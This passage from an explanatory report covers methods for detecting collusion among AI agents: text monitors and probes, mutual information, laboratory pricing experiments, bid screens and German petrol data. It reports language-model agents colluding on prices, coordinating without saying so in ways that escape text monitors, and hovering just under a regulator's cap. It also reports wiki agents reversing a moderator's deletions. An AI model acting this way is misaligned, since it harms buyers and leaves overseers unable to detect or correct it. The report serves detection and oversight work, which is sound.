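A related mistake was to search only for ordinary words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", which found just 33 revisions. After reading raw posts, Murtuza added terms the agents used, including "relay", "cohort" and "urgent", and the count rose to 4,320. All 132 revisions in a sample contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This supports the labels on the revisions the search found, but it can't show how many messages the search missed. The count is of saved versions of pages, not separate messages.

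Several errors in combining the files removed evidence without warning. One file put the wiki's name in front of each page title and another did not, so none of the 5,217 deletions matched a page. After the correction, 3,969 did. Processing also dropped some dates, and an early filter removed agents with few edits before the software could check whether they had restored deleted pages. The corrected data link 62 revisions, made under 53 names, to the deletions they reversed.

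A few general pages dominated the results. Adding eight of them to the corrected test would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Murtuza at first removed these pages from every analysis, which discarded the probable front page, where agents and the moderator had repeatedly undone each other's changes. The final version excludes the general pages only where their size would distort the result.

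One of the corrected findings is that pages had on average 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Murtuza reads this as a sign that deletions suppressed activity. The p-value rules out chance, but selection could also produce the drop. A moderator tends to delete pages that agents have just edited, so the week before a deletion would be unusually busy even if deletions had no effect.

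Murtuza acknowledges that the permutation test does not fully account for the connections between pairs that share an agent, and that with 606 agents of similar size it has limited power to detect moderate coordination. The labels rely on matching text patterns and miss several behaviours that the wiki investigators documented. The data cover a single incident, so the numbers may not apply to other agents.

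### Mutual information between actions

Some agents leave a record of actions but no messages. Mutual information measures how much one agent's action reveals about another's. For actions x and y, with joint probability p(x, y) and separate probabilities p(x) and p(y), it is:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players each choose the three moves equally often. If they choose independently, each of the nine combinations has a probability of 1/9, so every logarithm is log₂[(1/9)/(1/9)] = log₂ 1 = 0, and the mutual information is 0 bits. If the second player always makes the same move as the first, only three combinations occur, each with a probability of 1/3. The mutual information is log₂[(1/3)/(1/9)] = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, the maximum for three moves. It would also be 1.585 bits if the second player always made the move that beats the first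 player's, since each move would still determine the other.

Partial dependence gives low mutual information. If the second player matches the first half the time and otherwise picks one of the other two moves at random, the mutual information is 0.5 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.75 = 0.085 bits. This is hard to detect in short records, because two independent players would show about 0.1 bits on average over 30 rounds by chance. A permutation test can estimate this chance level by shuffling the order of one player's moves, provided that neither player's moves follow a pattern over time.

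*Information Theoretic Approach to Detect Collusion in Multi-Agent Games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) proposes mutual information between players' actions as a sign of collusion. The paper reports that this measure detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and it extends the method to poker, where players can't see all the cards. The measure is attractive for outside investigators because it needs only the actions and works in any game.

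A common cause can raise the mutual information between two players' moves just as much as collusion does. Suppose two players who have never communicated both choose the move that would have beaten a third player's previous move. They will always make the same choice, and if the third player's moves are evenly spread, their mutual information will be 1.585 bits. An investigator can check for this by grouping the rounds by the third player's previous move. Within each group the two players' moves never vary, so their mutual information is 0 and the shared rule explains all of the dependence. But this check works only if the investigator can observe the common cause, and an investigator who relied on it would also clear two players who had secretly agreed to follow the rule.

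Low mutual information does not rule out collusion either. If two sellers agree on a price and never change it, the mutual information between their prices is 0, because a constant price carries no information.

### What reading the messages can miss

The wiki agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Rose and colleagues tested a harder case, in which language-model agents played a card game and some groups colluded without saying so. A model that read the agents' conversation flagged colluding and honest runs about equally often. A flag and a clean result therefore each had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so neither would help an investigator judge whether the agents had colluded.

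The model Claude Sonnet did somewhat better after seeing examples of collusion from a different task, catching 11 of 20 colluding runs. Even if it never flagged an honest run, its not flagging a run would have a likelihood ratio of 9/20, or 0.45, and would lower a 50% suspicion of collusion only to 31%.

The experimenters had told the agents in the card game to collude. Rose and colleagues also examined environments where collusion arose without such instructions. In one of them, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that looked for open statements would have missed more than 99% of the episodes. Agents can be more open in other settings, as the wiki agents' thousands of messages show.

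Text monitoring is therefore much better at confirming collusion than at ruling it out. An investigator who finds no suspicious messages should still test the agents' actions for coordination. Before relying on a language model to monitor its agents' messages, a company should measure how often the model flags known colluding and known honest runs.

Companies also have access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders lack. Rose and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect collusion from this activity instead of from the model's text. In the card game, the best method for each of the four models separated colluding from honest runs almost perfectly. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed.

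## How AI agents collude on price in experiments

When agents leave no suspicious messages, an investigator must rely on their actions, which for sellers are mostly prices. Laboratory markets show what prices look like when agents collude. The experimenter sets the costs and demand, so they can calculate what competing sellers would charge, whereas an outsider studying a real market can only estimate that price.

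### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments use the market that Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied. Two sellers, each with a cost of $1 per unit, choose their prices at the same time, see what the other charged and then choose again, for hundreds of periods or more. The cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing. In a common version, seller i charges pᵢ and sells this many units:

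100 × exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)]

The sum covers all the sellers, including seller i.

At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. Here that price is about $1.47, and each seller earns $22.30 per period. At the monopoly price, about $1.92, the sellers' combined profit is as high as possible and each earns $33.75.

Experimenters measure the result by the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit:

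profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In one experiment, two agents earned an average of $27.36 each, compared with $22.30 under competition and $33.75 under monopoly pricing. Their profit gain was therefore (27.36 − 22.30)/(33.75 − 22.30) = 0.44. The gain is negative if sellers earn less than they would under competition.

In the same market, high prices need some protection from undercutting. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, one can cut its price to $1.66 and earn about $41.20 for one period, $7.40 more than before. But if its rival's response then brings both down to the competitive price for even one period, the seller loses $11.45, more than it gained.

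### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning programs in this market. For every pair of prices the sellers might have charged last period, such a program keeps an estimate of how much each possible next price would earn in the long run. After each period it revises the estimate for the price it chose:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

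Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the discount factor. The program starts by trying prices at random and gradually settles on the ones with the highest estimates. Because the formula includes future profit, the program can learn that undercutting lowers its profit later, without being told about price wars.

Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and found a profit gain of 0.86. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price, the rival punished it most strongly at first, then eased off over several periods. In Tran and Yu's version, the rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large as the first, and the seller that had cut first lost money overall.

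### Agents built on language models

Some researchers doubted that firms would use Q-learning programs to set prices, because the programs need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them. Language models need no such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in the same market. The agents could see past prices and their own sales but not the demand formula. They were instructed, in everyday language, to seek high long-run profit. The instructions did not mention retaliation or price wars, or that the rival was a computer program. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

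Small changes to the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both, but the first version brought profits close to those of a monopoly.

The effect may depend on the model. Lee and Park tried a similar pair of instructions in markets with three sellers. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price may attract customers, GPT-5's profit gain fell from 0.38 to 0.16, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.02 to 0.35. Neither difference was statistically significant, with only three runs per version. A company can reword its agent's instructions without telling anyone, so an outsider who sees prices change suddenly can't easily tell whether new wording or the rival's behavior caused it.

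Fish and colleagues also investigated why prices stayed high. They rewound a session, replaced the agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another session that advised avoiding a price war, and let the session continue. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. Agents also tended to charge less for several periods after a rival had charged less. This effect faded with time, as punishment did among the Q-learning programs.

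The pattern in the price records is weaker evidence of punishment than it looks. Tran and Yu calculate that when a rival cuts its price in this market, a seller maximizing only its current profit would cut its own price by 29% to 44% as much, because lower prices are then more profitable. They found a similar pattern in the prices of agents that considered only the current period and so had no reason to punish anyone.

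The two studies also give different impressions of GPT-5.2. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold for this newer model. Tran and Yu found that it matched a forced 10% price cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Their sessions were shorter, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end, so session length may explain some of the difference.

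### Which markets hold high prices

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. In the instructions, they gave "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and "myopic" agents a factor of 0.

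| Pairing | Average price | Rise over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | $1.47 | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one agent sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
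| Patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% |

If two patient agents both charge $1.80, the demand formula gives a profit gain of about 0.91, even though the price rise looks modest. Profits change little near the monopoly price, so sellers can charge well below it and still earn almost as much as a monopoly.

Prices never settled when a language model competed with a Q-learning program. They did settle when two sizes of the same model competed, but took 458 periods instead of about 195. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one moved its price around before following, so an outsider would see one seller acting as a price leader.

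More sellers generally meant weaker collusion, but the published percentages exaggerate how close the larger markets came to competition. Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the two-seller competitive price, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. If the demand settings stayed the same, the demand formula gives these corrected figures:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Published rise | Corrected rise | Share of the way to the monopoly price |
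|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 3% | 15% | 26% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, but they still charged noticeably above the competitive price. An investigator who uses the wrong competitive price in a real market can dismiss a case too early.

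Prices can also be too high to be good evidence of collusion. In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged $2.31, 57% above the competitive price. At that price, so many customers leave that the profit gain is only about 0.14. When instructed not to collude, the agents charged $1.04, which would leave each seller about $2 of profit per period instead of $22. The agents seem to have been poor at finding profitable prices in both cases.

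### Instructions and oversight

The same distinction weakens the finding, mentioned earlier, that agents built on DeepSeek-R1 tend to collude even when told not to. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports 20 runs of 300 periods for each set of instructions, using a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. The agents started near the competitive price.

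| Instructions | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, with notice that behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |

Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised prices but cut profits, leaving both buyers and sellers worse off. The profit gain was no longer clearly different from zero, which looks more like confusion than a successful cartel. The paper acknowledges that these instructions made the agents less rational, and reports that similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4. The evidence of collusion is stronger when the instructions didn't mention it, because the agents moved away from competitive prices and earned more by doing so. The paper uses these results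 to argue for certifying pricing agents.

The effect of active supervision also varies by model. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, by Anto and Vazquez, compared passive logging, a single request to revise a price, and a hard veto. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive level, while requests to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive level under all three. In its notes, it treated the regulator's cap as a limit to stay just below, so outsiders could look for prices that cluster under a known cap.

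### Auction agents that can talk

In the pricing experiments described so far, the agents could communicate only through their prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* gave agents an optional message channel in an auction with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Each agent had to maximise its own profit, and the instructions did not suggest a use for the messages. Trades took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price.

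Sellers proposed minimum prices, urged each other not to undercut and took turns getting the best trades. In one game, an agent suggested that the sellers ask for 65, 66 and 67. An outside observer would see asking prices in a narrow band, possibly with a regular change in who sells first. Some sellers also made private deals with buyers. One agreed to ask for 40 if the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52.

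The study tested models from mid-2025 and used another language model, o3, to rate each game for signs of illegal coordination. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. A high score indicates strong signs of collusion in the game's records, but it doesn't measure how much prices rose. The study reports no comparison with games in which agents could not send messages, so the effect of messaging on prices is unknown.

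Proposals do not always lead to coordinated action. When Tran and Yu let agents in a simulated financial market send one message per period, around 80% of the messages from one small model proposed acting together. None threatened punishment, and when one trader deviated, the others did not respond.

### How much outsiders lose by not seeing the reasoning

Lee and Park tested how well agents' reasoning reveals collusion by comparing what the agents wrote with how they priced. In markets with three sellers, the average profit gain was 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the smaller open models earned less than sellers would under competition.

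The Claude models' reasoning often revealed their coordination. In markets with two sellers, they wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly. GPT-5's stated attitude matched its behaviour less closely, but it described which rivals influenced its prices more accurately than any other model did. A monitor that looked only for inaccurate reasoning would therefore have given it a low priority. Lee and Park conclude that no single check of the reasoning is enough.

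Their measurements have weaknesses. They report that GPT-5's account matched its behaviour perfectly in most of six runs, but also that the average overlap was 0.59 out of 1. Both can't be true, because perfect matches in most runs would put the average above 0.59. They also counted a price as cooperative only if it was higher than the rival's previous price, so two sellers holding the same monopoly price would count as neutral.

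An experiment that steered DeepSeek agents by directly changing their internal activity gives stronger evidence that written reasoning can fail to reveal collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that steering moved the profit gain from 0.01 to 0.78, while a model reading the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. A panel of seven judge models did no better. But the steering was artificial, and an ordinary agent's reasoning might be more informative. The replacement experiment by Fish and colleagues shows that written reasoning can influence prices. Together, the two experiments suggest that reasoning is one influence on an agent's price and that readers may not be able to see the others.

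An agent that writes about retaliation does not necessarily retaliate. In Tran and Yu's experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and matched price cuts. Open models wrote about them in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate. Anto and Vazquez compared agents' private notes, their public justifications and a form in which they disclosed their own conduct. The form was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable.

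Outsiders who can't see the agents' reasoning therefore miss useful leads and sometimes a plain statement of cooperation. They probably lose more because they can't run the agents themselves. A company that runs the agents could copy the market, force one agent to cut its price, and see whether the other punishes it. This test wouldn't depend on what the agents had written.

### When high prices come from failed learning

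The paper on DeepSeek agents treats collusion as the only way to earn profits above the competitive level. Other researchers dispute this. Tran and Yu cite work by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel and by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, among others, that attributes the apparent punishment schemes of Q-learning programs to how the programs learn.

Tran and Yu's financial market shows how learning alone can produce a cartel-like result. The traders earn more jointly if each trades less aggressively. Q-learning traders ended up 86% of the way from competitive trading to a cartel, but when one traded more aggressively, its rival did not react, and it earned more by doing so. Random price movements had made some aggressive trades look bad, and the traders had stopped trying them. Traders that considered only the current period were even more cautious, although no threat of future punishment could have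 influenced them. The effect disappeared when the traders also learned from trades they had not made.

Language models can reach the same result through habit. A small Qwen3 model learned to order exactly the amount its instructions gave as the asset's value. In one version of the market, these orders happened to earn as much as a cartel would, but the model placed the same orders when it had no rival.

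The most informative observation is what happens after one seller cuts its price. Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and one charges $1.63 for a single period. The size of the rival's response distinguishes several kinds of behaviour:

| What the rival does | Its next price |
|---|---|
| Ignores the cut | $1.81 |
| Maximises only its current profit | $1.73 to $1.76 |
| Matches the cut | $1.63 |
| Cuts by 1.3 times as much | $1.58 |

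The first two responses are not punishment. The other two go beyond what current profit would justify, and they support collusion if they also make the original cut unprofitable. The forced-cut test is therefore good evidence that Calvano's programs, at least in Tran and Yu's repeat, had learned more than a bad habit, but researchers still disagree about what such responses prove.

Agents that punish price cuts and agents that don't can behave identically until someone cuts a price. Tran and Yu trained small language models against two scripted rivals, one that copied the agent's last price and one that often undercut it. Agents trained against the copying rival learned to keep prices high but did not learn to punish price cuts. Some of those trained against the undercutting rival learned to match its cuts. When Tran and Yu paired each kind of agent with a copy of itself, both pairs charged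 $2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. A 10% price cut paid off against the agents that didn't punish cuts but lost money against those that matched them.

This punishment appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even in those, price cuts of up to 5% were usually profitable. A rival's failure to punish a small discount is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate a large one. None of the language models learned on its own to start a price war against the undercutting rival, because they almost never tried one. Q-learning programs, which had 30 times as much experience, learned to do so in 49 of 50 runs. An investigator who looks only for price wars might miss agents that match each cut.

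Experimenters have two further tests for failed learning. They can tell an agent to care only about the current period. If prices stay high, fear of punishment can't be the reason. They can also change the currency so that every price and cost is ten times larger. Collusive prices should then rise tenfold too, but in one comparison six of seven language-model setups moved to a different point between the competitive and monopoly prices, so their prices depended partly on the numbers in their instructions.

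An outsider usually can't run either test, but can wait for a price cut made for reasons unrelated to the rival, such as a clearance sale or a software fault. One such cut is weak evidence, because the rival's costs may have fallen at the same time. Comparing several such cuts with similar markets where nobody cut prices would come closer to the experiment. If a seller could repeatedly have earned more by undercutting its rival, and the rival would not have responded, failed learning becomes a more likely explanation. Judging this requires estimates of costs and demand, which regret tests use to check whether a seller behaved competitively.

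### What each mechanism leaves in the price record

| Mechanism | Prices before a cut | After one seller cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment, as in Q-learning programs | High and stable | The rival cuts as much or more, then both prices recover over several periods |
| Matching the rival's last price | High and stable, sometimes at a round number | The rival makes the same cut, and the lower price persists or passes back and forth between the sellers |
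| Fear of punishment by an agent that would not punish | High and stable | No response, so the cut pays off |
| Price leadership between models of different sizes | One seller holds steady while the other gradually moves towards it | Not tested |
| Prices agreed through messages | Asking prices in a narrow band, sometimes with sellers taking turns | Depends on whether the sellers enforce the agreement |
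| Failed learning or a fixed habit | Often high, sometimes above the monopoly price or below the competitive one | Little or no response |
| Competition | Near the competitive price, moving with costs and demand | The rival follows part of the cut, by 29% to 44% in the standard market |
| Compliance with a price cap | Just below the cap | Not tested |

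## Screening market prices and bids

An outsider looking for collusion in real prices must first decide which of thousands of markets to examine. A screen is a statistical check that marks markets or accounts for closer investigation, but it does not prove collusion on its own. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari (2010) describe screens for rigged bids, fixed prices, divided markets and manipulated commodity prices. Companies can also screen themselves, for instance to decide whether to confess to an authority in exchange for leniency.

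### From markets to conduct

A structural screen identifies markets where collusion would be easy, and a behavioural screen identifies conduct that looks collusive. Idowu and colleagues list the usual structural signs: a few sellers who interact repeatedly and can see each other's actions, large gains from cooperating, and high barriers to new competitors. For AI sellers, an investigator would add fast repricing, public prices and a shared software supplier.

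An authority that goes looking for cartels, instead of waiting for a complaint or a confession, would normally work in this order:

1. Rank markets by structure, which is cheap to measure and changes slowly.
2. Run behavioural screens on the highest-ranked markets that have usable prices or bids.
3. Check whether costs, demand or shared software explain the flagged conduct.
4. Test what remains against a model of competition, then demand records from the companies.

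Screening markets by structure first makes a later flag more likely to be right, but the authority will miss cartels in markets where collusion looks unlikely, such as those with many sellers.

Behavioural screens have a mixed record. In the 1970s the US Department of Justice set up a unit to investigate identical bids for government contracts. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) reports that the unit found no conspiracies in six years. A cartel can easily avoid such an obvious sign by submitting different bids.

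### Steady prices

Cartels have two reasons to keep prices steady. Agreeing on a new price takes effort, and a cartel that passes on only part of each cost change is less likely to make its customers suspicious. The usual measure of steadiness is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Dividing by the mean lets an investigator compare price steadiness across cheap and expensive products.

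| Shop | Prices on five days | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12, 9, 11, 8 | 10 | 1.58 | 0.158 |
| B | 13.0, 13.1, 13.0, 12.9, 13.0 | 13 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Shop B charges more and its prices hardly move, so a variance screen would flag it. But suppose A buys its stock at a daily wholesale price and B buys under a yearly contract. If A's costs were 8, 10, 7, 9 and 6, and B's were 11.0, 11.1, 11.0, 10.9 and 11.0, then both shops added exactly 2 to their costs every day, and their prices differ only because of how they buy.

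Abrantes-Metz and colleagues based their screen on a real cartel for which they had cost data. Several companies had rigged bids to supply frozen seafood to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. The data came from a sentencing hearing, and the price of fresh perch served as the measure of cost for frozen perch. The cartel collapsed in 1988 after reports of an investigation.

| Dollars per pound | During the cartel | After its collapse | Change |
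|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | 3.544 | 2.970 | −16% |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.078 | 0.283 | +263% |
| Coefficient of variation of price | 0.022 | 0.095 | +332% |
| Mean cost | 0.722 | 0.771 | +7% |
| Standard deviation of cost | 0.114 | 0.173 | +52% |

Costs became more variable after the collapse, but not nearly enough to explain the change in prices. The price varied about two-thirds as much as the cost during the cartel and about 1.6 times as much afterwards. The second ratio may look too high for a competitive market because the prices are weekly but the cost figures are monthly averages, which understate how much costs moved. The drop in price alone would have been a poor signal, because an outsider without the later prices could not have known that $3.54 was too high.

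The perch evidence covers one product from one cartel, and prices may be unusually turbulent in the year after a cartel collapses. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied the screen to 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002. They looked for groups of neighbouring stations with high, steady prices and found none. The least steady station's coefficient of variation was only about one and a half times that of the steadiest, whereas the coefficient for perch more than quadrupled after the cartel collapsed. The researchers conceded that the screen might have missed real collusion, and they were unsure whether screening was a good use of an authority's resources.

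Steady prices are an even less reliable sign of collusion when software sets them. A human cartel avoids changing prices because each change needs a new agreement, but two agents that follow each other's prices can change them many times a day without a new agreement. A variance screen can still catch agents that settle on a fixed high price, as some do in experiments, but it could easily miss agents whose prices move constantly and stay high on average.

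### Testing bids

Bids give an investigator more information than market prices do, because each bid is an offer for a particular contract against particular rivals. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) proposes two tests for sealed bids and applies them to road-repair contracts in the American Midwest.

The first test checks whether firms bid independently after accounting for their costs. The investigator predicts each firm's bid from factors that affect its costs, such as its distance from the site, its spare capacity and the size of the job. The difference between the actual and predicted bids is called the residual. If the firms bid independently, the investigator should not be able to predict one firm's residuals from another's.

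Suppose firms A and B bid on five contracts, with these residuals as percentages of the predicted bid:

| Contract | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | +6 | −4 | +5 | −5 | −2 |
| Firm B | −5 | +5 | −6 | +4 | +2 |

The products of the paired residuals sum to −104, and each firm's squared residuals sum to 106, so the correlation is −104/106 = −0.98. Whenever one firm bids higher than expected from its costs, the other bids lower than expected, as they would if they were taking turns to win.

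A negative correlation between firms' residuals is stronger evidence of collusion than a positive one, because few innocent influences push residuals in opposite directions. The main one is capacity. A firm that has just won a large job may be too busy to bid low for the next, so competing firms can also take turns winning, and an investigator who leaves capacity out of the prediction could mistake this for a rota. Many innocent influences push residuals in the same direction, such as an unmeasured rise in the price of asphalt or a shared AI model that misjudges the same contracts. A positive correlation still does not clear the firms, because a cartel member that always bids a little above the chosen winner will produce one.

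The second test is for exchangeability, which means that a firm treats equal rivals equally. Suppose firms B and C are the same size, and firm A bids 2% lower when C has a depot near the site. If A is competing, it should also bid 2% lower when B has the nearby depot. If A bids higher instead, it may be leaving those contracts to B.

Both tests need the losing bids and the bidders' names across many auctions, which Abrantes-Metz and colleagues note are hard to collect. A careful cartel can also pass both tests. If every firm works out its competitive bid and then adds 10%, the correlations between the residuals stay the same and each firm still treats its rivals equally, but the buyer pays 10% more. The tests are therefore best at finding a cartel that has assigned winners or that includes only some of the bidders.

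### Screens trained on known cartels

Machine-learning screens start with auctions that authorities have already investigated. The investigator computes several statistics for each auction, labels it as rigged or not, and trains a program to find the combinations of statistics that best separate the two groups.

One common statistic is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. For bids of 100, 110, 111 and 112, the gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, so the statistic is 10. For bids of 100, 104, 109 and 113, it is 4/4.5, or about 0.9. A cartel produces the first pattern when its other members bid safely above the chosen winner and have no reason to think hard about the exact amounts.

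Published accuracy rates look good when the training and test data come from the same place. Huber and Imhof (2019) classified more than 80% of Swiss construction auctions correctly. *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels* (Huber, Imhof and Ishii, 2022) reports 88% to 97% accuracy for a cartel in Okinawa, but 82% to 88% when the Swiss and Japanese data are pooled. At that lower accuracy, most flags would be wrong if only one auction in twenty were rigged.

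In the Okinawa paper, Huber and colleagues found that a model trained on auctions from Japan or Switzerland was substantially less accurate when tested on the other country, because some competitive Japanese auctions looked like rigged Swiss ones. They recommend training a separate model for each country. Idowu and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as evidence that a model trained in one jurisdiction can transfer effectively to others.

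When a cartel includes only a few of the bidders, the honest bids make its pattern harder to detect. Idowu and colleagues describe how Wallimann and colleagues (2023) handled this by computing the statistics for small subgroups of bids within each auction. Idowu and colleagues also cite a proposal by Duso and colleagues (2025) to screen the text of companies' public statements for signs of collusion.

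The training data limit all these methods. The rigged examples come only from detected cartels, and the examples labelled competitive may include some undetected ones. The problem is worse for AI agents because no comparable collection of proven cases exists. An investigator could train a screen on simulated markets, but agents' prices there depend heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

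### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known attempt to find algorithmic collusion in a real market used public prices. German petrol stations must report every price change to a government unit within a minute, and anyone can look the prices up. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. A structural screen would have been little help because it would have flagged all 1,307 postcodes with exactly two stations.

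Assad and colleagues inferred from prices which German stations used pricing software, because nobody had published a list. A trade magazine reported that such software had been available there since summer 2017. The researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes, called structural breaks, in the number of price changes a day, the average size of a change, and the time a station took to respond to a rival. For each measure, they used a statistical test to compare every possible break week and chose the one that best divided the record into before and after periods.

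A single break is weak evidence of adoption, since 13,133 stations had at least one, so Assad and colleagues counted a station as an adopter only if two of its breaks came within four weeks of each other. They found 3,323 adopters, about a fifth of the stations. On average, stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine, and stations with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54.

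Even before 2017, adopters were in denser areas and faced more competition than other stations, so a simple comparison of margins could be misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore used what economists call an instrument, the share of *other* stations in the same brand that had adopted. They reasoned that a brand's head office makes it easier for its stations to adopt, but doesn't respond to conditions at any one station.

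| Where | Estimated change in average margin, cents per litre | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All adopting stations | +0.8 (about 9%) | Yes |
| Adopters with no rival in their postcode | +0.3 | No |
| Adopters with rivals in their postcode | +0.9 (about 11%) | Yes |
| Two-station postcodes, one adopter | −0.8 | No |
| Two-station postcodes, both adopters | +3.2 (about 38%) | Yes |

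The most striking result is that in two-station markets, margins rose only when both stations adopted the software. If it simply helped a station to predict demand or follow wholesale prices, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The comparison between stations with rivals (0.9 cents, standard error 0.2) and those without (0.3 cents, standard error 0.5) is weaker evidence, because the gap could easily be chance.

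The timing also suggests collusion. In two-station markets, the rise in margins was small and uncertain in the first year after both stations adopted pricing programs, then reached 3.9 cents. If the programs had failed to learn to compete, margins would probably have started high and fallen as the programs improved. Once both stations had adopted the programs, each also became 18 percentage points more likely to respond to a rival's price cut within five minutes. A station that expects its rival to match a cut almost at once has little reason to make one. The stations did not become more likely to follow a price rise.

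The estimates are imprecise, however, because only about 100 markets had two adopters. The 38% rise has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 66%. Assad and colleagues also estimate that the station that usually charged more became 13 percentage points less likely to undercut the other on a given day. A drop that large isn't possible, because the starting rate was only about 10%.

#### What uncertain adoption does to the result

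The dates of the adopters' breaks are much better evidence than the number of adopters, because more than half of the breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017. The number is not strong evidence by itself. If every station had a break in all three measures, at random dates over the three years, about 16% of stations would have two breaks within four weeks of each other, compared with the 21% observed.

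Even so, a break shows that a station changed how it set prices, but not why. If a brand's head office had ordered a new pricing policy that summer, its stations would show breaks and perhaps higher margins without any new software. The instrument would not remove this problem, because it relies on those same changes across a brand. The result also depends heavily on the instrument, since Assad and colleagues found a negligible effect on stations' margins without it.

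Errors in identifying adopters can also exaggerate the effect. Assad and colleagues say that missing some adopters would make their estimates too low, which is true when adopters are compared directly with other stations. When brands are compared, however, missing adopters can make the estimate too high. Suppose 40% of one brand's stations adopt and none of another's do, and the first brand's average margin rises by 0.4 cents more than the second's. The effect per adopter is 0.4/0.40 = 1 cent. If the break test finds only half the adopters, the first brand's adoption rate appears to be 20%, and the estimated effect doubles to 0.4/0.20 = 2 cents.

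It is not certain which software was on sale. The measures were chosen to match what one supplier, a2i Systems, promised its customers. Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany widely adopted a2i's software, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there.

The study's estimate of how much margins rise changed between versions, from 28% in 2020 to 38% in 2021. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), Clark and Ershov, two of the original team, gave almost 40% for markets of two or three stations where all had adopted algorithmic pricing. Ershov gave 30% in a 2024 talk. The later work stopped using the size of price changes as a marker of adoption and added responses to crude oil prices and local weather. The article that Assad and colleagues published in 2024 kept the main finding that margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if all of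 them adopt.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) states that the 2020 results "strongly suggest" the algorithms adapted to collude, while *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates the same version a "weak positive". There is fairly good evidence that something weakened competition where both stations changed their pricing, but weaker evidence that software learned to weaken it. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. They recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software, which would replace the most uncertain step in the study with direct data.

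### Prices and bids that carry messages

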